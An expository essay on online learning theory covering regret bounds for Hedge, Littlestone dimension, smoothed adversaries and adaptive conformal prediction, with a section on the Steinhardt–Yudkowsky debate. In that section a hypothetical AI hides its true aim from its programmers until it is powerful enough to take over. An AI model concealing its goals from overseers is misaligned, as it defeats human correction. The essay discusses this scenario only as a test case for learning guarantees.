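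Hedge's bound is further from the best possible when there are few experts. According to *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families* (2016), the bound holds for all T and N, but the proof that a single learning rate can't beat it applies only as both become large. For two experts, *Efficient and Optimal Fixed-Time Regret with Two Experts* (2022) shows that no learner can improve on Cover's figure of about 0.4√T by more than a constant. Over 10,000 rounds, Cover's figure is about 40 and Hedge's bound is about 59.

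### Cover's theorem and the average of T/2

Every learner, including one with low regret, makes T/2 expected mistakes when averaged over all sequences of T bits. A theorem that Cover proved in 1965 explains how low regret is compatible with this average. Suppose a designer specifies, for each sequence y, the expected number of mistakes Φ(y) that the learner should make on it. Cover asked which of these error profiles a learner can achieve.

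Rakhlin and Sridharan call a profile stable if flipping one bit of y changes Φ(y) by at most 1. Cover's theorem, as they formulate it, is that a learner can achieve a stable profile if and only if the average of Φ over all sequences is T/2. If the average is higher, some learner does at least as well as the profile on every sequence.

For example, with two rounds there are four sequences, and the expected number of mistakes has to average 1 across them. Suppose the designer wants few mistakes on 00 and 11 and accepts more on 01 and 10. A profile of 0.5 for the constant sequences and 1.5 for the mixed ones is stable and has the right average. The learner achieves it by guessing the first bit with a fair coin, then guessing that the second bit will match the actual first bit. A profile of 0 and 2 also has the right average, but it isn't stable, and no learner can achieve it because no learner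 can be sure of the first bit.

The proof gives the algorithm. At any point in the game, let V be the average of Φ over all ways in which the sequence could continue. Let V₀ be what V becomes if the next bit is 0, and V₁ what it becomes if the next bit is 1, so that V is the average of V₀ and V₁. The learner predicts 1 with probability

p = 1/2 + (V₀ − V₁)/2.

Stability ensures that p lies between 0 and 1. If the outcome is 0, the learner errs with probability p, which equals 1/2 + V₀ − V. If it is 1, the learner errs with probability 1 − p, which equals 1/2 + V₁ − V. In both cases, the probability of error is 1/2 plus the change in V. Over the whole game, V moves from T/2, the average of the profile, to Φ(y), so the expected number of errors is T/2 + Φ(y) − T/2 = Φ(y).

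Averaging over every possible future would take far too long, but Rakhlin and Sridharan show that the learner can instead draw one new random sequence for the remaining rounds each time it predicts, and the same mistake bounds hold in expectation. The learner uses these sequences only to calculate its predictions, and the real outcomes can still be anything.

A regret bound is an error profile in which Φ(y) is the number of mistakes the best expert makes on y plus a constant R. If the experts fix their predictions before the game, changing one bit of y changes each expert's total by exactly 1, so the profile is stable. By Cover's theorem, R must then be at least T/2 minus the average, over all sequences, of the number of mistakes the best expert for each sequence makes. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed in 1993 that this lowest value of R is the minimax regret.

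With a billion experts whose predictions resemble coin flips, the best expert averages about 4,700 mistakes in 10,000 rounds of coin-flip data. The learner averages about 5,000, so R is about 300. On a sequence that one expert predicts with only 100 mistakes, the optimal learner makes at most about 400. Such sequences are too rare to noticeably change the average. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues similarly say that most sequences look random to the learner and all the experts, and that the hard ones are those with a structure that one expert exploits.

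The designer thus decides which sequences the learner should do well on. In an example from Rakhlin and Sridharan, the profile favours sequences with unequal numbers of zeros and ones. If 30 per cent of the bits are ones, the learner errs in roughly 30 per cent of the rounds, without being told of the imbalance. Over 10,000 rounds, the allowance for the two constant experts is about 40, so the learner makes at most about 3,040 mistakes. Other profiles can favour other patterns. In the 1950s David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon built machines at Bell Labs that played a guessing game against people. By some accounts, the machines predicted the players' choices consistently better than chance, which was possible because people are poor at producing random bits.

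### Why logarithmic loss costs only ln N

Under logarithmic loss, the regret need not grow with T. The learner gives each of the N experts a starting weight of 1/N and announces the weighted average of their probabilities. After each outcome, it multiplies each expert's weight by the probability that the expert gave to that outcome. This is Hedge's update with η = 1, and it is also Bayes' rule with the starting weights as the prior.

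Because of the way the weights change, the probability that the learner gives to the entire sequence equals the plain average of the probabilities that the N experts give to it. An average of N positive numbers is at least 1/N times the largest of them. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

total loss of the learner ≤ total loss of the best expert + ln N.

With a billion experts, the total regret is at most about 20.7, whether the game lasts 100 rounds or ten million. By comparison, a forecaster who always announces a probability of one half has a loss of about 6,931 over 10,000 rounds.

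Luck helps experts much less under this loss. To finish with a loss c below T ln 2, an expert must assign the actual sequence e^c times the probability a fair coin would. An expert's probabilities for all sequences add up to 1, so it can do this on at most a fraction e^(−c) of them. On coin-flip data, the best of a billion experts therefore has less than a 1 per cent chance of beating T ln 2 by more than about 26. When the score is the number of mistakes, the luckiest of a billion experts makes about 300 fewer mistakes than average in a game of 10,000 rounds.

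Wu and colleagues extend the result to other losses that are curved enough that averaging several forecasts lowers the loss and cancels the term ηT/8. For the Brier score, the squared distance between the forecast probabilities and the outcome, the bound is 4 ln N, or about 83 for a billion experts. The term doesn't cancel when the loss counts mistakes, because the expected loss of a random choice among experts is exactly the average of their losses.

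### Giving some experts a head start

Hedge can start with unequal weights. If the starting weights add up to 1 and expert i begins with wᵢ, the same proof bounds the regret to that expert by ln(1/wᵢ)/η + ηT/8, so the bound is smaller for experts with larger starting weights. Freund and Schapire describe the starting weights as a prior that the designer should concentrate on the experts most likely to do well. Unlike a Bayesian's prior, it doesn't have to be accurate for the guarantee to hold, since a poor choice only weakens the bound for the expert that turns out to be best.

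Several good experts are easier to match than one. Suppose a billion experts start with equal weights, and 1 per cent of them have a loss of at most L. The bound on the learner's loss beyond L is then the same as if there were only a hundred experts and one of them had a loss of at most L. After retuning, the learner's loss over 10,000 rounds is at most about L + 152.

Online gradient descent also makes small corrections, but it works with a continuous range of predictors, such as all weighted sums of the inputs with coefficients up to a certain size. The learner keeps one set of coefficients and, after each round, shifts it slightly in the direction that would have reduced the latest loss. For squared loss, the shift is the prediction error times the input times a small step size. Perdomo and Recht quote a regret bound, which they trace to Zinkevich (2003), that has the same structure as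 Hedge's. One term falls as the step size grows, and the other rises with the step size and with T. Balancing the two gives regret of order √T, with the permitted size of the coefficients taking the place of ln N.

When one expert is a trusted baseline, such as an established medical protocol, giving it a larger starting weight lowers the bound on regret to it, but does not reduce the term ηT/8. If a designer gives the baseline half of the starting weight and divides the rest among a billion other experts, then over 10,000 rounds at a learning rate of 0.129, the bound for the baseline drops from 322 to about 166, while the bound for the others rises only to about 327. Almost all of the 166 comes from ηT/8. Lowering the learning rate to about 0.024 reduces the baseline's bound to 59 but raises the bound for the others to about 939.

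### Staying close to a trusted baseline

In *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World*, Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) propose COMPASS-Hedge, an algorithm that largely avoids this trade-off. Its expected regret to a designated baseline grows no faster than (log T)² in any environment. Its worst-case regret to the best expert is of order √(T log N), up to a factor of (log T)². If the losses are independent draws from one distribution and a single expert is best by a margin Δ, the regret is much smaller, of order (log N)(log T)²/Δ. According to the paper, earlier algorithms achieved two of these three guarantees at once, and Even-Dar and colleagues (2008) introduced the idea of combining constant regret to a baseline with √T regret to the best expert.

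COMPASS-Hedge follows a copy of Hedge with probability α, which starts small, and follows the baseline otherwise. The algorithm also has a budget B for Hedge's regret. If the baseline falls more than 2B behind some expert, α doubles and a new phase begins. If Hedge's regret exceeds B, the budget at least doubles, α returns to a small value, and a new stage begins.

In the kth phase of a stage, α is 2ᵏ⁻¹/(B + 1). Hedge can fall at most B behind the baseline during the phase, and the learner bears only a fraction α of that loss, so it loses less than 2ᵏ⁻¹ to the baseline. A phase ends and α rises only after the baseline has fallen 2B behind some expert. Hedge is within B of that expert, so it is about B ahead of the baseline, and the learner's share of that lead is at least 2ᵏ⁻¹ − 2. The gains from the completed phases nearly cover the possible loss in the current one, so the regret to the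 baseline within a stage is at most 2k − 1. The number of phases in a stage and the number of stages both grow like log T, which gives the bound of (log T)².

The guarantee for the best expert assumes that the adversary reacts only mildly to the learner. Hu and colleagues limit how much the expected losses can depend on the history of play, and require the total of these effects to grow no faster than √T. This guarantee doesn't cover an adversary that responds sharply to each move, but the guarantee for the baseline does.

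They also tested the algorithm on daily returns of S&P 500 stocks from 2015 to 2024, using two benchmarks: an index fund and Nvidia, the best single stock in hindsight. Ordinary Hedge accumulated large regret against both, while COMPASS-Hedge stayed close to both. This is encouraging, but it covers a single market over a decade in which one stock did extraordinarily well.

The logarithmic factors are a more serious concern for anyone who needs the worst-case guarantee. With a billion experts and 10,000 rounds, √(T ln N) × (ln T)² is about 38,600, almost four times the number of rounds. Unless the constant hidden by the notation is well below 1, the bound on regret to the best expert is then no better than the trivial bound of one mistake per round. Hu and colleagues leave open whether these factors are unavoidable or result from how their algorithm restarts.

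## What the guarantee still assumes: the choice of comparison class

Rearranging the definition of regret splits the learner's loss into two parts:

total loss of the learner = total loss of the best expert + regret.

Algorithms such as Hedge keep regret low on every sequence, but they cannot affect the best expert's loss, which depends on the designer's choice of experts and on the outcomes. Wu and colleagues therefore treat the comparison class as prior knowledge that the designer supplies before any data arrive.

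### What a larger class costs

If even the best expert predicts poorly, the obvious remedy is to add more experts. Suppose that the outcomes repeat the pattern 0 0 1 1 for 10,000 rounds, and that each expert uses a fixed rule to predict the next bit from the last k bits. A rule assigns a prediction to each of the 2ᵏ possible recent histories, so there are 2^(2ᵏ) such rules. The table uses Hedge's bound, √((T ln N)/2), and ignores the first k rounds, which lack a full history.

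| Bits remembered | Number of experts | Mistakes of the best expert | Bound on regret | Bound on the learner's expected mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5,000 | 59 | 5,059 |
| 1 | 4 | 5,000 | 83 | 5,083 |
| 2 | 16 | 0 | 118 | 118 |
| 5 | about 4.3 billion | 0 | 333 | 333 |
| 10 | 2¹⁰²⁴ | 0 | 1,884 | 1,884 |
| 13 | 2⁸¹⁹² | 0 | 5,328 | 5,328 |

With two bits of memory, one expert predicts the pattern, because each bit is the opposite of the bit two places earlier. More memory can't improve on that expert, but it keeps raising the bound. At 13 bits, flipping a coin has the better guarantee. The designer must choose k without knowing which row will turn out best.

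In the extreme case, the class contains one expert for each of the 2ᵀ possible sequences. On any sequence, some expert makes no mistakes, and by Cover's theorem the minimax regret is exactly T/2, which coin-flipping achieves. This regret bound is too large to be useful because no learner can predict every sequence well.

Unequal starting weights can limit how much the regret bound grows when the class is enlarged. Suppose the designer gives half the total weight to the rules without memory, a quarter to those that remember one bit, an eighth to those that remember two, and so on. At a suitable learning rate, the bound for the rule that captures the pattern rises only from 118 to about 156, even though the class now includes rules with memories of any length.

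In *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, Steinhardt extends this idea to the class of all computer programs, with more weight on shorter ones. If a program of n bits starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, the best regret bound relative to it is about √(0.35nT). A learner would need about 3.5 million rounds to guarantee an error rate within one percentage point of a 1,000-bit program's. As with Solomonoff's mixture, no program could compute such a learner's predictions.

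### Counting mistakes with a tree

These bounds depend on the number of experts or the weight each one gets, so they don't cover a class with infinitely many equally weighted experts. Some infinite classes are still easy to learn. Suppose a factory receives parts from an unlimited number of machines, at most three of which are faulty, and a faulty machine makes only bad parts. Each possible set of up to three faulty machines is an expert. A learner that trusts each machine until that machine delivers a bad part makes at most three mistakes.

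In 1988 Nick Littlestone found the measure that explains this. It uses a tree with an input at each branching point and two branches from there, one for the label 0 and one for the label 1. The class *shatters* the tree if, for every path from top to bottom, some expert gives the labels along that path. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest shattered tree in which all paths are equally long, which is three for the factory.

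To use such a tree, an adversary shows the learner the input at the top, declares the opposite of the learner's prediction to be the correct label, and follows the branch for that label to the next input. If the tree has depth d, a deterministic learner makes d mistakes in d rounds, and some expert's predictions still match every label.

Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm never makes more than d mistakes when some expert is perfect. In each round, it splits the experts that have made no mistakes into those predicting 0 and those predicting 1, then predicts with the group that has the higher Littlestone dimension. Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz explain in *Agnostic Online Learning* (2009) why every mistake lowers the dimension of the remaining class by at least one. If both groups had the same dimension as the whole class, we could join their trees under the new input to get a shattered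 tree one level deeper, which contradicts the definition of the dimension.

Randomising can at best halve the number of mistakes here. In *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension*, Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) showed that the lowest expected number of mistakes a learner can guarantee is exactly half the average length of a walk down a shattered tree, where a fair coin toss decides each branch and the tree is chosen to make that average as large as possible. Sometimes randomising doesn't help at all. If at most one machine is faulty, the adversary can keep presenting new machines, tossing a coin to decide whether each is faulty, until one is. This takes two steps on average, so the optimum is one expected mistake, the same as for a deterministic learner.

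### An easy class that an adversary makes impossible

Suppose an engineer tests identical beams, one per round, and predicts each time whether the beam will break under that round's load. Loads lie between 0 and 1, and a beam breaks if the load reaches its unknown strength. Each possible strength defines an expert. Theorists call this set of experts the class of thresholds on [0, 1].

This class is very easy to learn if the loads are independent draws from one distribution. The engineer can predict that a beam will hold unless an equal or lighter load has already broken one. This rule fails only when the new load is the lightest so far to break a beam. By symmetry, the chance of that in round t is at most 1/t, so the expected number of mistakes over 1,000 rounds is at most about 7.5, whatever the distribution.

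An adversary that chooses the loads can make the engineer wrong in all 1,000 rounds. It begins with a load of 0.5. If the engineer predicts a break, the beam holds, so its strength is above 0.5, and the next load is 0.75. If the engineer now predicts that the beam will hold, it breaks, and the next load is 0.625. This is a binary search, in which each outcome halves the interval of strengths that remain possible. The interval is never empty, so some expert has made no mistakes.

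Even if the engineer randomises, the adversary can decide each outcome by a fair coin toss and continue the search in the half that remains. The engineer then makes T/2 mistakes on average and the best expert makes none, so regret grows in proportion to T. The class shatters trees of every depth, so its Littlestone dimension is infinite.

In the batch setting, the corresponding measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For thresholds it is 1, because no beam that breaks under a load of 0.3 holds under 0.6. A finite VC dimension is enough for learning from independent examples. The Littlestone dimension is never smaller than the VC dimension, and it can be far larger because the next input in a tree may depend on the labels so far. Blanchard and Kpotufe (2025), in *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries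 in Online Learning*, call classes with finite Littlestone dimension "somewhat contrived". According to Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2020), in *Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning*, the dimension is infinite for neural networks too.

For a single threshold, this is less of a problem in practice, because after 50 rounds of binary search the adversary has to choose loads that differ by about one part in a quadrillion, which no real test rig could do. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*, cite a proof by Maass and Turán that with n possible cut-offs the optimal mistake bound is log₂ n, rounded down. The bound is 9 mistakes for a thousand cut-offs and 19 for a million.

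Rounding helps much less with complex classes. A neural network with a billion parameters of 16 bits each can represent at most 2 to the power 16 billion functions, so its Littlestone dimension is finite. But the general upper bound, the base-2 logarithm of the number of functions, still allows 16 billion mistakes.

Daga and Ramu also work out the exact dimension for intervals, such as an alarm that should sound only when a reading falls within some band. With 1,000 possible readings, the dimension is 18. The natural method is to wait for a reading inside the band and then search for each end separately. For about half of all domain sizes below 100,000, an adversary can force one more mistake from this method than from the optimal learner. On random streams, however, the optimal learner that Daga and Ramu construct makes more mistakes on average than the natural method, so an engineer who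 expects ordinary readings would do better with the natural method.

### When no expert is perfect

Most real data contain errors that no expert in the class predicts. Ben-David and colleagues showed that regret can still be low if the Littlestone dimension d is finite. They replaced the infinite class with a finite one. When the Standard Optimal Algorithm runs on the labels that a given expert would give, it disagrees with that expert in at most d rounds. A copy of the algorithm that reverses its answer in exactly those rounds therefore reproduces the expert's predictions. There are roughly Tᵈ ways to choose the rounds, so there are roughly Tᵈ copies. If Hedge uses these copies as its experts, its regret is at most about √((dT ln T)/2). For the factory with three faulty machines, that is about 372 over 10,000 rounds.

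Researchers knew in 2009 that regret of order √(dT) is unavoidable, but the best known upper bound was larger by a factor of √(ln T). *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues, 2021) closed this gap by proving that every class has a learner whose regret is at most a constant times √(dT).

This follows from a result about sampling. Suppose an auditor keeps a random sample from a stream of items, and an adversary picks each new item after seeing which earlier ones the auditor kept. A sample of fixed size can represent the whole stream, however long, with respect to every set in the class exactly when the class has finite Littlestone dimension. The dimension is infinite for cut-offs on a continuous scale, so an auditor checking for readings above some unknown cut-off can't rely on the usual sample-size formulas when the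 people supplying the readings react to the audit.

Filmus and colleagues replaced T in the regret bound with k, the number of mistakes the best expert makes. The optimal regret is then √(kd) + d, up to a constant. An excellent expert in the class therefore reduces both parts of the learner's loss, which are the best expert's mistakes and the regret.

A designer can get much stronger guarantees by assuming a little about the errors. Suppose that one expert is always right but that each label the learner sees is wrong with probability at most 25 per cent, independently of the others. Ben-David and colleagues bound how often the learner's answers differ from the true labels, not the noisy ones. With 1,000 experts, the expected number is at most about 52. Over 10,000 rounds, up to about 2,500 of the noisy labels may be wrong, so the learner can be far more accurate than the labels it learns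 from. The bound doesn't cover an adversary that chooses which labels to corrupt.

A designer may also require the learner always to use a rule from the class, perhaps because no other rules have been approved. The Standard Optimal Algorithm often breaks this condition, since its answers to different inputs need not match any one expert's. *Optimal Randomized Proper Online Learning* (2026) proves that when some expert is perfect, a randomised learner can meet the condition with an expected number of mistakes of order d log T, and that for some classes no such learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The best earlier bound contained the sixth power of the logarithm, which is about 600,000 for 10,000 rounds. Unless its constant was tiny, that bound exceeded the number of rounds and was therefore uninformative.

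### Adversaries that cannot aim precisely

The adversary in the beam example wins because it can place each load exactly where it wants. Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari asked in *Online Learning* (2011) what happens if random noise disturbs its moves. In the version that later became standard, the adversary chooses a probability distribution in each round, and the input is drawn from it. The distribution may not give any region more than 1/σ times its probability under a fixed base distribution. If the base distribution is uniform and σ is 0.01, the narrowest distribution the adversary can choose places the load uniformly at random within a range of total width 0.01. The adversary can still choose the labels freely. Theorists call an adversary restricted in this way a smoothed adversary.

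A rough calculation shows why the engineer can now learn. The engineer can divide the possible strengths into a million equal intervals and use only their upper endpoints as experts. Any other strength gives the same predictions as the endpoint just above it, except for loads that fall between the two. In each round, the chance that the load lands in a particular interval is at most 1 in 10,000. Over 10,000 rounds, there is about a 99 per cent chance that no interval receives more than ten loads. In that case, the best possible strength beats the best endpoint by at most ten mistakes. Hedge's expected regret with a million experts is at most 263, so its regret relative to every possible strength is at most about 273. Without the noise, the adversary could make this regret about 5,000.

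Haghtalab and colleagues extended this argument to many other classes. Their bound depends on the VC dimension, the size of the perturbations, and how many pairs of functions it takes to enclose every expert tightly from above and below. *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (2021) shows that the adversary can still cut the range into 1/σ windows and run a binary search over them. With σ = 0.01 there are 100 windows, enough for about six steps. For thresholds, regret is therefore at least of order √(T log(1/σ)), which grows very slowly as the noise shrinks.

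Noise alone isn't enough, because an adversary that may use windows as narrow as it likes can keep narrowing them and continue the binary search forever. Blanchard and Kpotufe worked out which sets of allowed distributions make learning possible. For an oblivious adversary and a class with finite VC dimension, they consider trees whose branching points are regions where two experts disagree. Some allowed distribution must give each of these regions a probability of at least ε. Learning is possible exactly when, for every ε above zero, the depth of such trees is bounded. They also show that for linear classifiers a single algorithm achieves sublinear regret under every set of distributions where sublinear regret is possible, without needing the set as an input. Most of their procedures would be too slow to run.

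The rough calculation for beams used the base distribution to choose the grid. Chen and Yu (2026), in *Agnostic Smoothed Online Regression with Adversarial Responses*, study a learner that doesn't know the base distribution and predicts numbers under squared loss. Their algorithm has regret of order √(CdT), up to logarithmic factors, where C is 1/σ and d is the counterpart of the VC dimension for numerical predictions. They also prove that no learner can do much better with linear predictors of two or more dimensions. Earlier results show that if the learner knows the base distribution, the bound grows only with the logarithm of C. For C = 10,000, the square root is 100 and the natural logarithm is about 9, so not knowing the base distribution makes the bound much larger.

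Chen and Yu's algorithm can't be run on problems of realistic size because it applies Hedge to (2T + 1)ᵀ hypotheses for T rounds, which is about 10²³⁰ for 100 rounds. They mention concurrent work by Voitovych and colleagues on a practical classification method that fits a model to weighted past data once per round. That method's regret bound is larger by a factor of about √d.

Smoothness is a demanding assumption in an environment that keeps changing. If the inputs pass through K regimes that don't overlap, the base distribution must give each regime a probability of at least 1/C. These probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so C must be at least K. If every round brings a new kind of input, C is at least T, and the bound √(CdT) is no better than the trivial one. The results on smoothed adversaries therefore apply well to noisy measurements but are of little use for a system that keeps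 meeting new situations.

### Whether the guarantee assumes anything

Steinhardt wrote his essay to rebut the view that only Bayesian methods can avoid strong assumptions. A Bayesian starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis and updates it on the data, while a frequentist judges a method by how it would perform across the data that might arise. Steinhardt argues that a regret bound assumes only that some expert does well, while the Bayesian guarantee assumes that the data came from the prior, which is very rarely true.

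For a finite class, Steinhardt is right that the proof needs no assumption about the outcomes, as long as the losses are bounded and the learner's coin flips stay hidden. The blogger who told him that the problem belongs to game theory also wondered why an opponent able to predict the learner's whole strategy couldn't predict its random number generator. The worry is reasonable, because ordinary generators are deterministic and an adversary that discovers the starting value can predict every draw. For thresholds and most other infinite classes, the designer must also make an assumption about the inputs, such as smoothness.

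In the comments on the essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, asked how Steinhardt's favourite algorithm would handle a change of context. He imagined a self-improving AI that maximises smiles and has so far always done so by making people happy. Once it is intelligent enough, it realises it should hide its real aim from its programmers, and once it has nanotechnology, it fills the universe with tiny smiling faces.

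Suppose one expert predicts that the system's actions will be good, and another predicts that they will be good only until the system is powerful. Both have made the same predictions so far, so Hedge has multiplied their weights by the same amounts, and any difference between their weights comes from the starting weights. Once the system is powerful, Hedge would soon shift its weight to the expert that was right, and its regret would stay within the bound. But it would have to observe at least one failure first, and in Yudkowsky's story that is too late.

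Steinhardt replied that the scenario is a poor test, because nobody can say without a lot of hand-waving whether a method solves it. He also doubted that context changes would trouble any agent intelligent enough to function at a human level. Another commenter objected that context changes trip up humans very often, which seems to me the better argument.

He suggested giving the learner an extra action, "query programmer", with a small fixed penalty of, say, 0.001. The learner would ask whenever it was seriously uncertain, and the penalty would eventually push it to act alone. He admitted that this would need some way to bound the regret of the other actions. Yudkowsky's own rough proposal was similar, a Bayesian system that notices ambiguities in its model and asks the programmers about them. Plaut and colleagues later proved guarantees for learners that ask a mentor.

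Steinhardt also conceded that with literally no assumptions, "we're completely screwed", because moving any speck of dust might make the universe explode. He considered assuming that a program shorter than 10¹⁵ bits determines the consequences of our actions. But for every such program, a slightly longer one behaves identically until the next decision and then gives that decision severe consequences. The halving algorithm illustrates how little the assumption achieves, since its guarantee allows about 10¹⁵ mistakes with that many programs. Steinhardt added that a Bayesian doesn't escape the problem, but only gives the troublesome programs a low prior. He thought it was an important open question which assumptions would justify confidence about actions that could have extreme effects.

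So the guarantee itself assumes nothing about the data, but that won't reassure anyone who shares Yudkowsky's worry. Anyone who expects good predictions after the change must still assume that some expert in the class will predict well after it, and that the mistakes the learner makes while finding that expert will be tolerable.

The two also disagreed about what Bayesian reasoning is for. Yudkowsky regards it as a background theory of knowledge, so he expects a Bayesian explanation whenever a frequentist algorithm works. A theorem that Wu and colleagues present gives this view some support. Under mild conditions, the minimax regret equals the expected regret of a forecaster who knows the probability distribution of the outcomes, when an adversary has chosen that distribution to make that regret as large as possible. The minimax regret of about 300 for a billion coin-flipping experts over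 10,000 rounds fits this pattern, with fair coin tosses as the adversary's distribution.

The theorem doesn't supply the algorithm, though. A forecaster who is certain that the outcomes are fair coin tosses expects the same loss from every prediction, so has no reason to prefer Hedge to "always 0". Steinhardt similarly objects that, although some Bayesian rule does at least as well as any given decision rule, the theorem proving this doesn't help anyone choose the prior. Yudkowsky answered that he tests a theory of knowledge by whether it gives right answers with unlimited computing power and a well-calibrated prior. Someone who has such a prior should use it, but regret bounds are for designers who don't have one, and neither man shows that such designers are rare.

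### An answer to Hume?

In the eighteenth century David Hume argued that we can't justify induction, the practice of expecting past regularities to continue. Logic alone doesn't establish that they will, and arguing that induction will work because it has worked so far is circular. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz uses regret bounds to avoid this circularity, most fully in his 2019 book *Hume's Problem Solved*.

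Schurz argues for relying on induction without trying to show that it is reliable. He considers a forecaster who weights the available prediction methods by their past success, a strategy he calls meta-induction. The regret theorem guarantees that, whatever the world is like, this forecaster will do about as well in the long run as the best available method. If a clairvoyant kept outperforming the scientists, the forecaster would come to follow the clairvoyant. Schurz then observes that scientific induction has been the most successful method so far. A meta-inductivist therefore has a reason to rely on it, and the theorem behind that reason doesn't presuppose that nature is uniform.

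Sterkenburg examined this argument in two papers, published in 2019 and 2020, and concluded that it comes remarkably close to a real justification, with two qualifications. First, the argument needs the factual premise that there is something like a single scientific method with a clearly better record than its rivals. Second, it justifies following that method only for now, because its record could deteriorate. I would add that the theorem concerns average performance over many rounds, while Hume's doubt also applies to the next prediction.

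Sterkenburg also raised a challenge about the pool of methods. The basic theorem compares the forecaster with a fixed, finite list, but people keep inventing new methods, so Schurz needs a form of optimality that allows the list to grow. The forecaster can partly meet this need by reserving a starting weight of 1/(n(n + 1)) for the nth method and, until that method exists, counting its loss as equal to the forecaster's own. Regret towards each new method then accumulates only from the day it joins. For the thousandth method, the best bound over 10,000 rounds is about 263, the same as with a million methods from the start. But the bound keeps growing as methods are added, and it doesn't cover losses the forecaster could have avoided if a good method had been available earlier.

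The choice of starting weights also raises a puzzle that Nelson Goodman posed in the 1950s. Every emerald examined so far fits the rule "all emeralds are green", but also fits a rival rule that emeralds are green if first examined before some future date and blue otherwise. Methods that use these two rules have identical records until that date, like Yudkowsky's two experts. A meta-inductivist can favour the green rule only by giving it more weight at the start, and the regret theorem holds whichever rule is given more.

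## Guaranteed error rates for learners that may widen an answer or abstain

A regret bound doesn't determine a learner's error rate, which also depends on how good the best expert is. A learner that may give a vaguer answer, or none at all, can guarantee an error rate in advance for every sequence. The bound of T/2 mistakes doesn't apply because its proof requires the learner to answer 0 or 1 in every round. In exchange, some of the learner's answers give the user very little information.

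### Ranges that widen after a miss

Suppose a hospital wants to forecast tomorrow's emergency admissions. A single number will usually be wrong, so the hospital wants a range and accepts a one-in-ten chance that it misses. Conformal prediction is a family of methods for building such ranges around any model's forecasts. In a simple version, the hospital takes 99 past days that it didn't use to train the model and ranks the model's errors on those days by size. It then extends the range above and below tomorrow's forecast by the 90th smallest error. If the days are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, tomorrow's error is equally likely to take any of 100 ranks, so the range contains the true number with probability 90 per cent.

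An epidemic would break that assumption. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, therefore let the requested error rate change from round to round. The target stays at α, but in round t the learner builds its range as if the target were α(t), and afterwards it sets

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t)),

where err(t) is 1 if the range missed and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size that the designer chooses. A lower α(t) gives a wider range. With a target of 10 per cent and γ = 0.05, each miss lowers α(t) by 0.045 and each hit raises it by 0.005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

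The guarantee depends on α(t) always staying between −γ and 1 + γ. If α(t) falls below 0, the learner answers with a range that contains every possible number, so it can't miss, and α(t) goes back up. If α(t) rises above 1, the learner answers with an empty range, which always misses, and α(t) comes back down. Each step changes α(t) by at most γ, so it can't go more than γ below 0 or above 1.

Adding up the updates over T rounds gives α(T+1) = α(1) + γ(αT − number of misses), or, rearranged,

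(number of misses)/T − α = (α(1) − α(T+1))/(γT).

Because α(T+1) can't leave its interval, the realized error rate differs from the target by at most (max{α(1), 1 − α(1)} + γ)/(γT). If α(1) = 0.1, γ = 0.05 and T = 1,000, this is 0.95/50, or 1.9 percentage points. That limit applies to missing too rarely. The rate can exceed the target only if α(T+1) is below α(1), and α(T+1) can't be lower than −0.05, so the excess is at most 0.15/50, or 0.3 points. The hospital's ranges will therefore miss between 81 and 103 times in 1,000 days.

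The proof requires no assumptions about the outcomes or the quality of the model, so the guarantee holds even against an adversary that knows the next range in advance. Gibbs and Candès also tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks. The adaptive ranges did well on all 12, while ranges with a fixed setting clearly failed on at least four, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

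### Meeting the target without looking at the data

A learner can also meet a 10 per cent error target without giving any information about the outcomes, by answering "any number at all" in nine rounds out of ten and giving an empty range in the tenth. Over 1,000 rounds it misses exactly 100 times.

Perdomo and Recht reach nearly the same strategy from a serious starting point. They want to set upper limits that the outcomes stay below in a fraction q of the rounds. Their rule sets the highest possible limit whenever the success rate so far is at or below q, and the lowest possible limit otherwise. The gap between the success rate and q shrinks as 1/T, even though the rule doesn't use the outcomes. They conclude that such a guarantee has nothing to do with measuring uncertainty.

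The adaptive method behaves similarly when the step size is large. With γ = 1, the bound for 1,000 rounds shrinks from 1.9 points to 0.19. But a miss at the starting value of 0.1 then lowers α(t) by 0.9, and the learner has to answer "any number" for the next eight rounds. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005 in their experiments to keep the ranges stable, but the bound for 1,000 rounds is then 18 points, too loose to guarantee much. The good results on stocks came from a reasonable model and a sensible step size, neither of which the theorem requires.

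Misses can also come in clusters. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the online guarantee as weaker than the usual one because it holds only on average over the stream. Suppose γ is again 0.05 and the hospital's ranges are right for 181 days in a row. α(t) rises from 0.1 to just above 1 over those days, and an adversary can then make the next 23 ranges all miss before α(t) drops below 0. The error rate over the 204 days is about 11 per cent, but the earlier successes don't help a patient who arrives in the last three weeks.

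Perdomo and Recht describe a randomised method that achieves the target both on average over all rounds and within chosen groups of rounds, such as weekends or days on which the limit was high. Alternating between the highest and lowest limits doesn't achieve the target within groups, because the learner would always succeed on days with a high limit and always fail on days with a low one. The proof assumes that the adversary, much like a smoothed adversary, draws each outcome from a distribution that doesn't put too much probability in a narrow interval.

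### Calibrated probabilities

A weather forecaster can say less by giving a probability, since "a 50 per cent chance of rain" commits to less than "rain". A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days with a forecast of 30 per cent, and likewise for every other forecast. The usual measure adds up the discrepancies over all the values p that the forecaster has announced:

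calibration error = Σ |(rainy days with forecast p) − p × (days with forecast p)|.

Calibration, like the error rate of a prediction range, involves no comparison class. The two are closely related, and the main strategy in *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* (2025) uses a calibrated forecaster.

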